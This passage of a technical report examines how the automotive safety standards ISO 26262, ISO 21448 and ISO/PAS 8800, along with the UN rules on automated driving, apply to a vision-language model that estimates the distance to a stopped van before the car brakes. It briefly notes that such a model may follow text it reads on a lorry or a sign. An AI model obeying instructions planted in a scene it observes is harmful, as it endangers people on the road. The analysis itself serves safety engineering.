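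A car in town comes up behind a stopped vehicle on nearly every trip, which justifies E4. A maker could get a lower rating by describing the situation more narrowly, for example as a delivery van parked just after a bend, but the braking function has to deal with other stopped vehicles too. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) reports finding no guidance in the standard on how to rate a situation that is rare for vehicles in general but routine for some, such as driving over railway tracks, which a bus does on every run if its route crosses them.

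C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, and in this car no driver is trying to. If drivers were attentive, 90 to 99% might brake in time, which would make the event C2 and lower the result to ASIL C. Becker and colleagues similarly assumed that trained drivers make hazards in city buses easier to control, but they warn that this may not hold at higher levels of automation. Ratings in older examples can therefore be too low for this car. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the loss of a front-view camera under ASIL B, and adds that automation will move some systems to higher ASILs because drivers will be less able to help.

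Needless braking gets a lower rating because the driver behind can often brake as well, and any collision that follows is less likely to be fatal.

Engineers rate the item without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains, so the maker can't lower the ASIL by pointing to a plausibility check inside the braking system. Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal. For the van, the goal might be "The car shall brake in time to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle in its lane", at ASIL D. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), engineers derive all later safety requirements from these goals. Such requirements might include that the hardware detect memory errors and that the software reject any image more than 0.2 s old.

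An 8 m overestimate can defeat this goal just as a broken camera can. ISO 26262's requirements cover the broken camera but largely omit the overestimate because of how the standard defines failure.

### When nothing has broken

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the standard's vocabulary, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make part of a system fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. An estimate of 30 m for a van 22 m away is an error, but it counts as a failure only if a fault caused it, and a VLM can produce that estimate with every weight as trained and every multiplication correct.

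The first edition, from 2011, defined failure more loosely, as the loss of an element's ability to perform a function as required, and a note named incorrect specification as one source of failure. Under that wording, a maker could have argued that misjudging the distance to a van was a failure. The 2018 edition dropped the note and limited failures to those caused by a fault.

Lockstep processors can detect a hardware fault, but not a wrong estimate from a model that is working as built. Two processor cores run the same program, and a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle. If one core makes an arithmetic error, the outputs differ and the car can switch to a safe state, such as a controlled stop. But if the model's estimate of the distance to the van is wrong, both cores compute the same 30 m, so the circuit detects no difference.

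ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which covers software, also excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it. Becker and colleagues similarly treated acceleration limits that protect standing bus passengers as outside the standard's scope, because a bus can knock people over while all its electronics work. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance insufficiencies.

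It is harder to decide whether ISO 26262 applies to errors introduced during development, because the standard also covers systematic faults, which come from mistakes in specification, design or production. If a supplier trained the model on data in which some distances in feet were labelled "metres", an assessor could reasonably attribute the resulting wrong estimates to a systematic fault, since a better process would have caught the mistake. It is much harder to call it a systematic fault when a model trained on clean data still misjudges vans in low sun, because nobody can point to a mistake.

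### What can break around the model

| Fault | Possible effect in the car | Common protection |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error changes one of the model's weights | Garbled text, or a plausible but different distance | Error-correcting memory, checksums on the stored weights |
| A processor core computes wrongly | Any wrong distance | Lockstep cores, self-tests |
| The camera link repeats an old image | "Stopped van 30 m ahead" again and again as the car closes in | Image counters and time stamps |
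| The model's answer arrives late | The car brakes late | A timer that slows the car if no answer arrives |
| The program that reads the text drops a decimal point | "30.0" becomes 300 m | Strict checks on format and range |

ISO 26262 suits all of these, including the faults at the image and text interfaces, because each has an identifiable cause and an engineer can inject it to test the protection. The effects of even a single flipped bit vary widely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶, which would probably ruin the model's text in an obvious way. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by less than 1% and may not affect the output. The dangerous faults fall between these extremes, where the model still writes a believable but wrong distance.

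Detecting a fault also takes time. If the program needs 0.3 s to recognise that the camera image has frozen, the car's delay in that case rises from 0.5 s to 0.8 s. The largest overestimate the car can tolerate when the model estimates 30 m then falls from 30% to 10%.

### Why the failure-rate targets don't apply to estimates

The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. For ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour of operation, or one in 100 million hours. ISO defines the failure rate of a hardware element as

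λ(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

where f(t) is the probability density of failure at time t and 1 − F(t) is the probability that the element has survived until then. ISO assumes that the rate is constant.

This describes a component that works until it breaks at an unpredictable moment, largely independently of the same component in other cars. A model that tends to misjudge vans, however, has that weakness from the first day. Every car with the same model and camera is likely to make a similar mistake in a similar scene, so a low sun could affect much of the fleet on the same evening. Hours are also a poor unit, because a car can spend an hour on an empty motorway without meeting a stopped vehicle, or meet dozens in an hour of city traffic.

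A maker who nevertheless read 10⁻⁸ per hour as the permitted rate of dangerous overestimates could hardly test for it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous overestimate. Ten thousand test cars, each driving an hour a day, would need 82 years.

The opposite mistake is to treat a computer's "ASIL D" rating as evidence that the model running on it is safe. Even the hardware's own safety metrics hold only under stated conditions. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026), a Chinese trade-press article, gives an example from engineers at the chipmaker Novosense. A chip's safety manual may assume monitoring by an external watchdog, a separate circuit that checks whether the chip is still responding. If the customer relies on the chip's internal watchdog instead, the calculated metrics no longer apply.

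Diagnostic coverage, which is used to calculate these metrics, is the percentage of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. A diagnostic coverage of 99% therefore doesn't mean that the system catches 99% of wrong distances, or that a reported lower bound holds 99% of the time.

### Software requirements that fit badly

ISO 26262 is based on the V-model, in which engineers refine requirements step by step until they reach the code, then test the result level by level in reverse order. An assessor can trace a requirement such as "brake when the obstacle is within stopping distance" to particular lines of the braking program. No lines of the VLM's code correspond to "do not place a stopped vehicle more than 30% too far away", because that code consists mostly of matrix calculations that stay the same whatever the model has learned. What the model has learned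 about distance is stored in its weights.

In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, Abboush (2026) similarly says that trained classifiers can diagnose sensor faults accurately, but that their opaque decisions are hard to reconcile with the traceability ISO 26262 requires. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) argues more broadly that linear processes such as the V-model offer limited flexibility for modern machine learning.

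Test coverage has the same weakness. Branch coverage is the percentage of a program's branches that the tests have run. A braking program with one "if" statement has two branches, and two well-chosen tests cover both. A neural network runs nearly the same calculations on every image, so testing it on a single photograph of an empty car park could run almost all its code. The maker could report branch coverage close to 100% without testing the model on any image of a van.

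ISO 26262 highly recommends low complexity in software at every ASIL, and a VLM with billions of weights is hard to reconcile with that. One of the standard's criteria for choosing a programming language is an unambiguous and comprehensible definition. A VLM's behaviour depends partly on a prompt in English, and Theodoridis and colleagues found that a small change in the prompt's wording can alter the model's accuracy. A maker may still depart from a requirement by giving a written rationale, which is subject to evaluation. For a VLM, that rationale would have to rest on evidence that its distance estimates are good enough, but ISO 26262 doesn't specify that evidence.

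Tests are less reliable when a model's outputs vary between runs. If the model seriously overestimates the distance in one picture on 1 call in 20, a test that makes one call will miss the problem 95% of the time. A tester needs about 60 calls on that picture for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Turning off random token selection removes most of the variation, but parallel processors can still add numbers in a different order from run to run, and the tiny difference this makes can change which of two almost equally probable digits the model outputs.

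A carmaker that buys its VLM may have no access to the training data and no right to inspect the weights. ISO 26262 allows for components developed without a particular car in mind, and 董 describes how this works for chips. The chipmaker shows that the chip meets its ASIL under a list of assumptions. The supplier that builds the chip into a control unit shows that the assumptions hold there, and the carmaker shows that the vehicle meets its safety goals. Disputes still arise, for instance when a customer uses a chip rated for ASIL C in an ASIL D system.

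A VLM supplier could provide a similar list, covering the lens, the camera's height, the image size and the exact prompt. This would be useful because changing the lens alone can make a distance estimate badly wrong. But a chipmaker also supplies an analysis of how parts of the circuit can fail and what happens when they do. Nobody can yet write the equivalent for a model's weights.

The standard has two other routes for reused software, but they don't help much either. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), the draft of a new edition, covers the qualification of software components and "proven in use" arguments. Qualification needs a specification to test against, and a general-purpose VLM rarely comes with one for distances. A proven-in-use argument needs a record from the same or nearly the same conditions of use. A chatbot that answers questions about photographs for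 millions of people doesn't build up such a record for braking. Even a record from road use might no longer apply after a model update.

ISO 26262 is voluntary, but 董 reports that three mandatory Chinese standards, for emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving, now require a review of functional safety documents alongside vehicle tests. The review is required because vehicle tests can't reproduce every fault inside a chip. However, the hardware documents can be complete without showing whether a VLM can tell 22 m from 30 m.

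### Splitting the requirement between two channels

A maker that can't bring a VLM up to ASIL D may try ASIL decomposition, which gives separate parts of the system redundant requirements that can have lower ASILs. The standard allows an ASIL D requirement to be split into two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. The maker might assign ASIL B to both the VLM and a radar, with either able to trigger the brakes.

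The VLM would then have to meet the software requirements for ASIL B, and most of the difficulties with tracing, complexity and coverage remain at that level. Assigning the VLM only QM avoids them, but the radar channel then has to meet ASIL D alone. Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

The two parts must be sufficiently independent. exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms* explains this as the absence of two kinds of failure that would break a safety goal: cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail, and common-cause failures, in which one event disables both. Failures A and B are dependent when

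P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B)

Suppose the maker pairs the VLM with a depth network instead of a radar, and each seriously overestimates the distance in 1 encounter in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 encounter in a million. But if half of each one's errors occur together because of glare in their shared camera, both would be wrong in about 1 encounter in 2,000, or 500 times as often.

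ISO warns that diversity, meaning different solutions to the same requirement, doesn't guarantee independence. Two VLMs from different developers may have learned from many of the same pictures. ISO's examples of shared causes are mostly physical, such as a common power supply or water in a compartment that holds two control units. Read strictly, the definition of dependent failures doesn't cover errors caused by the glare, since neither network has a fault. A maker could therefore complete the required analysis and still have two channels that miss the same van, unless it also tests how often they are wrong together.

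*A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the 2011 definition of freedom from interference, which covers only cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. This condition matters when a VLM shares a computer with the braking program. If the VLM uses too much memory or processor time, the braking program may run late, so engineers give each program its own protected memory and guaranteed time, or use separate processors. This separation can be enough for a VLM that only suggests which lane to take. It doesn't protect a braking program that uses the VLM's "30 m" estimate as input, because the wrong number arrives through the intended connection.

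### The third edition

The 2018 edition is still in force. ISO confirmed its software part in 2024 and lists that part as due for revision. Forecasts for the third edition differ. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the testing and certification company UL, gave 2027 as the earliest publication date. *Automotive Standards Update*, a blog post by the training and consulting firm Omnex, put the Draft International Standard, on which national standards bodies vote, in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028.

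Parts of the standard are already ahead of Omnex's schedule. Twelve-week ballots on Part 8 and on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), a set of guidelines, opened on 14 October 2026 and should close around 6 January 2027. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2026), which covers decomposition and dependent failures, was a working draft when its comment period closed in March. Publication in 2027 now looks possible, though it could be delayed if voters raise many objections.

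UL expected the new edition to adapt the software part to machine learning, add guidance on handling training data and align the standard with ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles. It also expected the new edition to extend the annex on configurable software, which covers calibration data, the standard's term for values that engineers load after building a program, such as an engine's idle speed. A model's weights are also data loaded into a program, so the annex may be a natural place for them, although nobody can say what one weight among billions does or test its limits, as an engineer can with idle speed. Omnex listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in neural networks, among the gaps for the committees to address.

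Both drafts now at ballot still exclude nominal performance from their scope. Unless that changes before publication, a wrong distance estimate that isn't caused by a fault will remain outside ISO 26262.

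## What do SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 add?

ISO 21448 covers wrong distance estimates that no fault has caused, which ISO 26262 leaves out. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. The standard gives carmakers a way to analyse these errors but sets no numerical limit on them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same approach to the AI component itself.

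### How a working system causes a crash

A performance insufficiency is a limit on what a working system can do, such as a model's tendency to overestimate the distance to small vans. It does no harm until a triggering condition occurs, such as a small van parked in the car's lane. The car then brakes too late, and the collision injures a courier standing at the van's rear doors.

The specification can also be insufficient. For example, it might require "the distance to the van" without defining where that distance starts. If the camera is behind the windscreen, perhaps 2 m behind the front bumper, a correct estimate of 30 m means the car has only 28 m of road. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) adds foreseeable misuse to the causes that the standard covers. If the car's VLM also takes spoken requests, a passenger's "hurry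 up, that van is miles away" could enter the same prompt as the camera image.

Engineers who have analysed camera systems will think of triggering conditions such as glare and rain. A vision-language model's distance estimates have others, which a checklist written for ordinary detectors would probably omit.

| Triggering condition | How it could lengthen the estimate | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
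| Low sun or oncoming headlights | Glare washes out the van's edges or hides the van | Film the same approach at different times of day |
| Rain or a dirty windscreen | Contrast drops, as it does with real distance | Spray the windscreen and repeat the approach |
| Wording of the prompt | "How far ahead is the road clear?" may draw a longer answer than "How far away is the van?" | Rerun all the tests after every change of wording |
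| Ambiguous reference | With vans at 22 m and 30 m, the model gives the right distance to the wrong van | Stage scenes with two similar vehicles |
| Unfamiliar object size | A van 1.9 m high at 22 m looks as tall as a 2.6 m van at 30 m | Include unusually small vehicles |
| Changed camera optics | A wider lens makes everything look smaller | Rerun the tests with every approved camera |
| Text in the scene | The model copies the "30" from a speed-limit sign | Cover the sign and compare the answers |

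In the invented case, a mistake about the van's height or a change in the camera's field of view could each produce the whole error. An object's height in the picture is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a model that takes a 1.9 m van for a 2.6 m one multiplies the distance by 2.6/1.9, which turns 22 m into 30 m. Replacing a camera that has a 60° field of view with one that has 76° shrinks everything in the picture by about the same factor. A garage could make that change when it replaces a cracked windscreen, and the new camera would pass every electrical check.

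The prompt is the easiest of these things to change by accident. An engineer can reword it in a minute without thinking of it as a change to the braking system, yet Theodoridis and colleagues found that new wording can lower a model's accuracy. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks, such as text that someone puts up to fool the car, to cybersecurity standards.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas according to whether the maker knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the van:

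| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A large white van in daylight, which the model places correctly in every test | A small van against low sun, which the model places too far away |
| Unknown | A van with a roof rack, which nobody tested and which causes no trouble | A van with polished rear doors that reflect an empty road, which nobody thought of |

The maker must reduce the risk from both hazardous areas. For a known scenario, Patel and colleagues list measures such as changing the function, improving the sensor, adding a redundant sensor or building in a fail-safe response. When driving into low sun, for example, the car could slow down or rely on radar instead of the VLM's estimate. The maker has to find an unknown scenario before it can address it. If a test drive turns up the polished doors, they become a known hazardous scenario, and the maker can then work on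 reducing the risk.

This search is harder with a VLM than with a detector trained to recognise eleven types of object. The input includes text as well as an image, and the model may respond to anything it learned from its training text, including things that have nothing to do with driving. People who know cameras and roads won't list many of these as hazards.

The maker eventually has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Under ISO 21448, the remaining risk must meet an acceptance criterion, and the maker shows that it does by reaching a validation target in testing. Suppose the acceptance criterion is that a wrong distance estimate causes the car to hit a stopped vehicle no more than once in 100 million km. If the car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane every 5 km, that is one collision in 20 million encounters. If a radar can also trigger the brakes by itself and misses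 one stopped vehicle in 1,000, independently of the VLM, the criterion allows the VLM to fail once in 20,000 encounters. A suitable validation target would be 60,000 representative encounters without a dangerous overestimate, which supports that rate with 95% confidence.

These figures are invented. If the radar tends to miss the same vehicles as the VLM, 60,000 encounters without a failure are much weaker evidence than the maker needs. The standard leaves the choice of criterion to the maker, who has to defend it.

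### Finding objects in bad conditions

Tests of VLMs mostly use ordinary scenes, but Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, used PeSOTIF, a set of 1,126 road pictures chosen because they are likely to make perception fail. Some show rain, snow, fog or glare, some have artificial disturbances added, and others contain unusual objects such as overturned trucks. Ten VLMs, the newest from late 2025, had to locate every object by writing the coordinates of a box around it as text. They were compared with two dedicated detectors, YOLOv5, which has a long record in industry, and the newer RT-DETRv4.

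The main score counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Gemini 3 scored 0.695, higher than both detectors. In natural bad weather, the best VLMs found more of the objects than YOLOv5, by over 25%, and came close to RT-DETRv4. In the pictures with artificial disturbances, however, YOLOv5 had the best precision and RT-DETRv4 found the most objects. RT-DETRv4 also drew slightly tighter boxes overall, scoring 0.420 to Gemini 3's 0.407 when results were averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

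Gemini 3 needed a visual aid to do this well. The team drew a ruler along the top and left edges of each picture before showing it to the VLMs, with numbered marks at every tenth of the width and height. Without the marks, Gemini 3's main score fell from 0.695 to 0.525, and that of Doubao, the next best model, fell from 0.535 to 0.391. All the other VLMs dropped below 0.25, and RT-DETRv4 then beat every VLM on every score. A software update that stopped drawing the ruler would therefore substantially reduce Gemini 3's performance, even though the model itself had not changed.

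Zhou and colleagues measured boxes rather than distances, and a box that counts as correct can still give a badly wrong distance. If the model's box has the right width but half the right height, the overlap is 0.5. A program that calculated distance from the box's height would then put the van at 44 m instead of 22 m. At an overlap of 0.95, the same kind of error would put the distance off by about 5%, so the stricter score, on which the dedicated detector led, is a better indicator of suitability for braking.

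The answer format also reduces precision. The prompt asked for coordinates to two decimal places, and in a picture 600 pixels high, a step of 0.01 is six pixels. A person 50 m away might be only 24 pixels tall in such a picture, so rounding alone could change that height by an eighth. Training would not fix this, because the insufficiency is in the specification.

Because VLMs are also slow, Zhou and colleagues recommend them as a second check for rare cases where ordinary detectors fail. This fits their results: a VLM that recognises an overturned truck in fog could signal the car to slow down, but the car would still need to get the distance from another source.

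### What a single limit conceals

A maker that tests a system against noise or fog will probably end up with one limit per hazard, such as "safe up to this much noise". *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) examines what such a limit leaves out. Priyadershi and Frtunikj work at NVIDIA and tested the company's own Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter VLA related to the later model that Li and colleagues timed. Alpamayo R1 outputs a path of 64 waypoints and a short written explanation, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead".

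The researchers ran the model on 1,996 recorded drives, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances: four strengths of random pixel noise (σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening, brightening and two densities of fog. They call the resulting 15,968 disturbed runs "attacks", although nobody was trying to deceive the model. For each run, they measured the average distance between the model's waypoints and the recorded path. They counted a noise level as safe if this error averaged less than 15% above its value with clean images.

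Over all the drives together, the model was safe up to σ = 50. The results for separate manoeuvres differed:

| Manoeuvre | Drives | Highest safe noise level tested | Severe deviations, as a share of runs with a changed explanation | Severe deviations, as a share of all disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 30 | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Keeping lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
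| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stopping at a signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The severity figures come from the 5,443 runs in which the disturbance changed the model's explanation. In those runs, the path moved about five times as far from the clean-picture path as in the other runs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted these shifts statistically into six bands and called the top two severe. The last column, calculated here from their counts, gives severe cases as a share of all disturbed runs of that manoeuvre. It excludes large deviations in runs where the explanation did not change.

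The researchers argue that the single limit is needlessly strict for the four manoeuvres that stayed safe at σ = 70. The evidence for this is weak. On the drives sorted into manoeuvres, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 m and the permitted error was 2.209 m, so the combined result failed at that level by 5 mm. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the drives, stopping at a signal stayed safe at σ = 70 in only 56% of the samples, and crossing an intersection in 58%. The 15% allowance also permits more extra error in manoeuvres that the model already does badly. The extra is 37 cm when stopping at a signal but only 20 cm when keeping lane.

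The finding on severity is firmer. The model tolerated more noise when stopping at a signal than when keeping lane, but severe deviations were about four times as common at signals on either measure. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest a plausible reason. Traffic lights stand out even in a noisy picture, so the model seldom misreads them, but when it does, it drives on instead of stopping. Lane keeping depends on faint markings, and noise there causes small steering errors.

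Among runs where the explanation changed, strong noise and brightening shifted the path by similar amounts on average, but 7.5% of the shifts under noise were severe, compared with 4.9% under brightening.

"Severe" means only that the path changed a lot, since the study had no record of whether the car would have hit anything. The manoeuvre closest to the invented case is nudging around a parked vehicle, and the evidence for it comes from seven drives. For the van, the study is more useful as a guide to testing than as a source of limits. For each kind of approach, such as a van after a bend or a van in a queue, the maker should report how often the estimate fails and, separately, how badly. Priyadershi and Frtunikj would accept a manoeuvre only if it met both a noise limit and a limit on severe deviations. They don't set the second limit, because it depends on how much risk society will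 accept, so someone still has to supply an acceptance criterion.

### From the vehicle down to the model

ISO 21448 covers the vehicle's functions, while ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the AI elements inside them. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. It leaves the vehicle's hazard analysis to those two standards.

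ISO/PAS 8800 covers risk from "output insufficiencies", as well as from systematic errors and random hardware errors, according to ISO. An output insufficiency is an output that isn't good enough although nothing has malfunctioned, such as the 30 m estimate. The document also describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a maker can use in its safety argument. One such property is robustness. A robust distance estimate changes little when rain or a new prompt changes the input but the van stays where it is.

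*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the process to a network that detects stop signs. The table pairs some of the steps with what a maker might write for the van.

| Step | Hawkins's stop-sign detector | Possible version for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Safety need of the vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | The car stops behind a stationary vehicle from 50 km/h |
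| Requirement on the AI system | Detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, and place it within 1.2 m of its true position | Overestimate the distance by more than 25% in no more than 1 in 20,000 approaches |
| Conditions in which it must hold | Rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and hidden or damaged signs | The same weather and light, plus vehicle size, prompt wording and text in the scene |
| Data | Pictures like those from the car's own camera, covering each workable combination of conditions | Measured distances for pictures from this camera, including small vans and pairs of vans |

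The maker must trace each requirement back to the one it came from, or to a cause of insufficiency it has identified. The maker must also report where the AI system falls short, so that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle can compensate. If the VLM fails its requirement in low sun, for example, they need to design the braking system to account for its unreliable estimates in those conditions.

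A system could meet some of Hawkins's numerical requirements without achieving their purpose. A detector could satisfy the 95% rule by recognising 19 of every 20 stop signs in every frame, even if it never recognised the other one. A separate requirement limits false detections to about 1% of frames, but at 30 frames a second that still allows a phantom stop sign roughly every three seconds. The vehicle's decision program therefore has to wait for consistent detections across several frames, which leaves less distance for stopping.

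The detector outputs boxes, so Hawkins then has to convert the 1.2 m limit into a measure of overlap between boxes and show that the conversion is valid. A VLM that answers in metres has a small advantage, because its maker can write the requirement in metres and test the answers without a conversion.

The data requirements cover whether the pictures resemble those seen in use, whether their labels are accurate, whether rare cases appear often enough, and whether the set is complete. A complete set soon needs a lot of pictures. Hawkins's simplified list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The example has about 52,000 pictures of 43 classes of sign. Spread evenly, that would be 30 pictures per combination, or less than one per class of sign in each combination. Hawkins reduces the number by requiring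 only viable combinations, and fills gaps with synthetic pictures. For the van, varying the prompt wording or vehicle size would multiply the combinations again.

ISO/PAS 8800 also has a chapter on safety during operation. It covers collecting data from vehicles in use, assessing the risks those data reveal, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining and reapproving the model when necessary. The car in the example can check many of its estimates after the fact. If it stops 3 m behind the van, and its wheel sensors show that it travelled 19 m after taking the picture, the van was 22 m away at that moment, not the 30 m the model estimated. Recording these comparisons across a fleet could reveal a triggering condition that nobody had thought to test, but only after a car had already acted on the wrong estimate.

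### When another company trained the model

Much of this assumes that the carmaker controls how the AI system is developed. If the carmaker instead buys a general-purpose VLM whose developer doesn't disclose its training data, several requirements become hard to satisfy.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a managed life cycle for the datasets used in development, with a safety analysis of their gaps and a trace from each data requirement to a safety requirement. A carmaker can't analyse gaps in data it hasn't seen. It can't tell whether the distances in the training data came from lidar, from people's guesses or, as with SpatialVLM, from another network. It also can't rule out that the public driving pictures it uses for testing were in the training data, which might make the model do better on the test than on the road. The carmaker can avoid that last problem by recording new test pictures and keeping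 them private, though this is costly.

Verification must also give confidence that the system has no unintended functionality. This is a reasonable requirement for a stop-sign detector, but a general-purpose VLM has many abilities that the braking system doesn't need, such as translating text and writing poetry. It may also follow an instruction that it reads on the back of a lorry. The maker can design the braking system to accept only a number in a fixed format, but an irrelevant ability could still affect that number.

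The supplier also controls later changes. Zhou and colleagues couldn't test Grok 2 without the ruler because its developer had already withdrawn the model. If a carmaker's safety evidence applied to only one version, the carmaker could no longer use that evidence once the supplier withdrew that version, unless its contract guaranteed access or the weights ran on its own hardware. And if monitoring reveals a new triggering condition, only the supplier can retrain a closed model, so the buyer has to compensate with a prompt, a filter or a lower speed.

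ISO/PAS 8800 covers a vehicle's interactions with outside AI elements but not the development of those elements. If the VLM runs in a data centre, the carmaker would have to account for how its answers affect the car, while the document would be only an optional reference for the company that built the VLM.

These difficulties don't rule out a bought model. Hawkins's example starts from a network trained for an autonomous truck and justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes. A maker could likewise choose a fixed version of a VLM with open weights and train it further on distances the maker has measured. That would give the maker control over the last stage of training, though not over what the model learned before. Without access to the weights, the maker can only test the model from outside. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that the usual ways of estimating a network's uncertainty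 need the weights or retraining, whereas their method only requires running the model on altered images and recording the results. Such tests can provide strong evidence about performance, but they don't reveal the missing history of the training data.

### A revision in parts

ISO lists the 2024 document as due for revision. A proposed second part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), would have been another publicly available specification, but the committee abandoned it on 16 March 2026. On 7 October, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards instead. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning.

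Neither project has a draft to vote on yet, and neither scope mentions language models or prompts. Detailed rules for a VLM's distance estimates would fit best in one of the later parts, so they are probably years away. Worked examples may arrive sooner, in an ISO technical report. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), the entry for that report from the German standards body DIN, lists June 2026 as the start of work.

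### The UN rules on automated driving

Alongside the voluntary ISO standards, the United Nations has agreed rules with legal force for self-driving cars. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) approved two texts with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, which recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to make it law. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety agency, had asked for public comments on the draft in January.

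The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, isn't in force yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it was expected to take effect about a month after the vote, but the formal procedure takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the text becomes binding when it is adopted, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

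The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within a stated ODD, which means SAE Level 3 and above. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when asked. The car in the invented case, which has nobody watching the road, is therefore covered. If the same VLM supported a driver who had to keep watching, the car would fall under other rules. The warehouse robot isn't covered because it isn't a road vehicle.

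A manufacturer has to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case, which the approval authority reviews. It must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. The car has to record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the car's performance on the road and report significant events. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules depend on these elements more than on fixed tests with pass marks.

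For the van, this means that the authority will ask why the manufacturer believes the car avoids stopped vehicles and what evidence supports that, rather than whether the model's error is below some number of metres. A benchmark in which the VLM judges distances better than people do would be poor evidence, because the regulation compares the car with people's driving, not with their distance estimates.

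The details are still changing. In September, delegates were reviewing a revised guide to interpreting the rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Do the standards cover VLMs at all?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that VLA planners are "not yet covered by automotive safety standards", and they use ISO 21448 only as the closest frame of reference. ISO/PAS 8800 gives their claim considerable support. It concentrates on established kinds of machine learning and doesn't go into the details of particular methods. Its introduction states that AI applications are too varied, and change too fast, for detailed requirements. It doesn't specify how many prompt wordings to test or what share of unanswerable questions a model must decline.

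The opposing view is that these documents already apply because they don't depend on a particular technology. According to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 is meant for functions whose safety depends on situational awareness derived from sensors and processing algorithms. A VLM that detects a stopped van in a camera image fits this description as well as radar software does. ISO/PAS 8800 isn't restricted to specific AI methods either. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the UN approach technology neutral.

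The second view is right about the manufacturer's duty. ISO 21448 does not exempt estimates that arrive as text, so a manufacturer that follows the standard must look for triggering conditions in the prompt as well as in the weather. Priyadershi and Frtunikj's complaint is better read as one about the standards' content, and on that point it is correct. An assessor reviewing the van case can insist on an acceptance criterion and evidence for it, but if the manufacturer proposes one dangerous overestimate in 20,000 approaches, neither ISO document gives a figure to judge that number against.

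## What do robot and machinery standards require?

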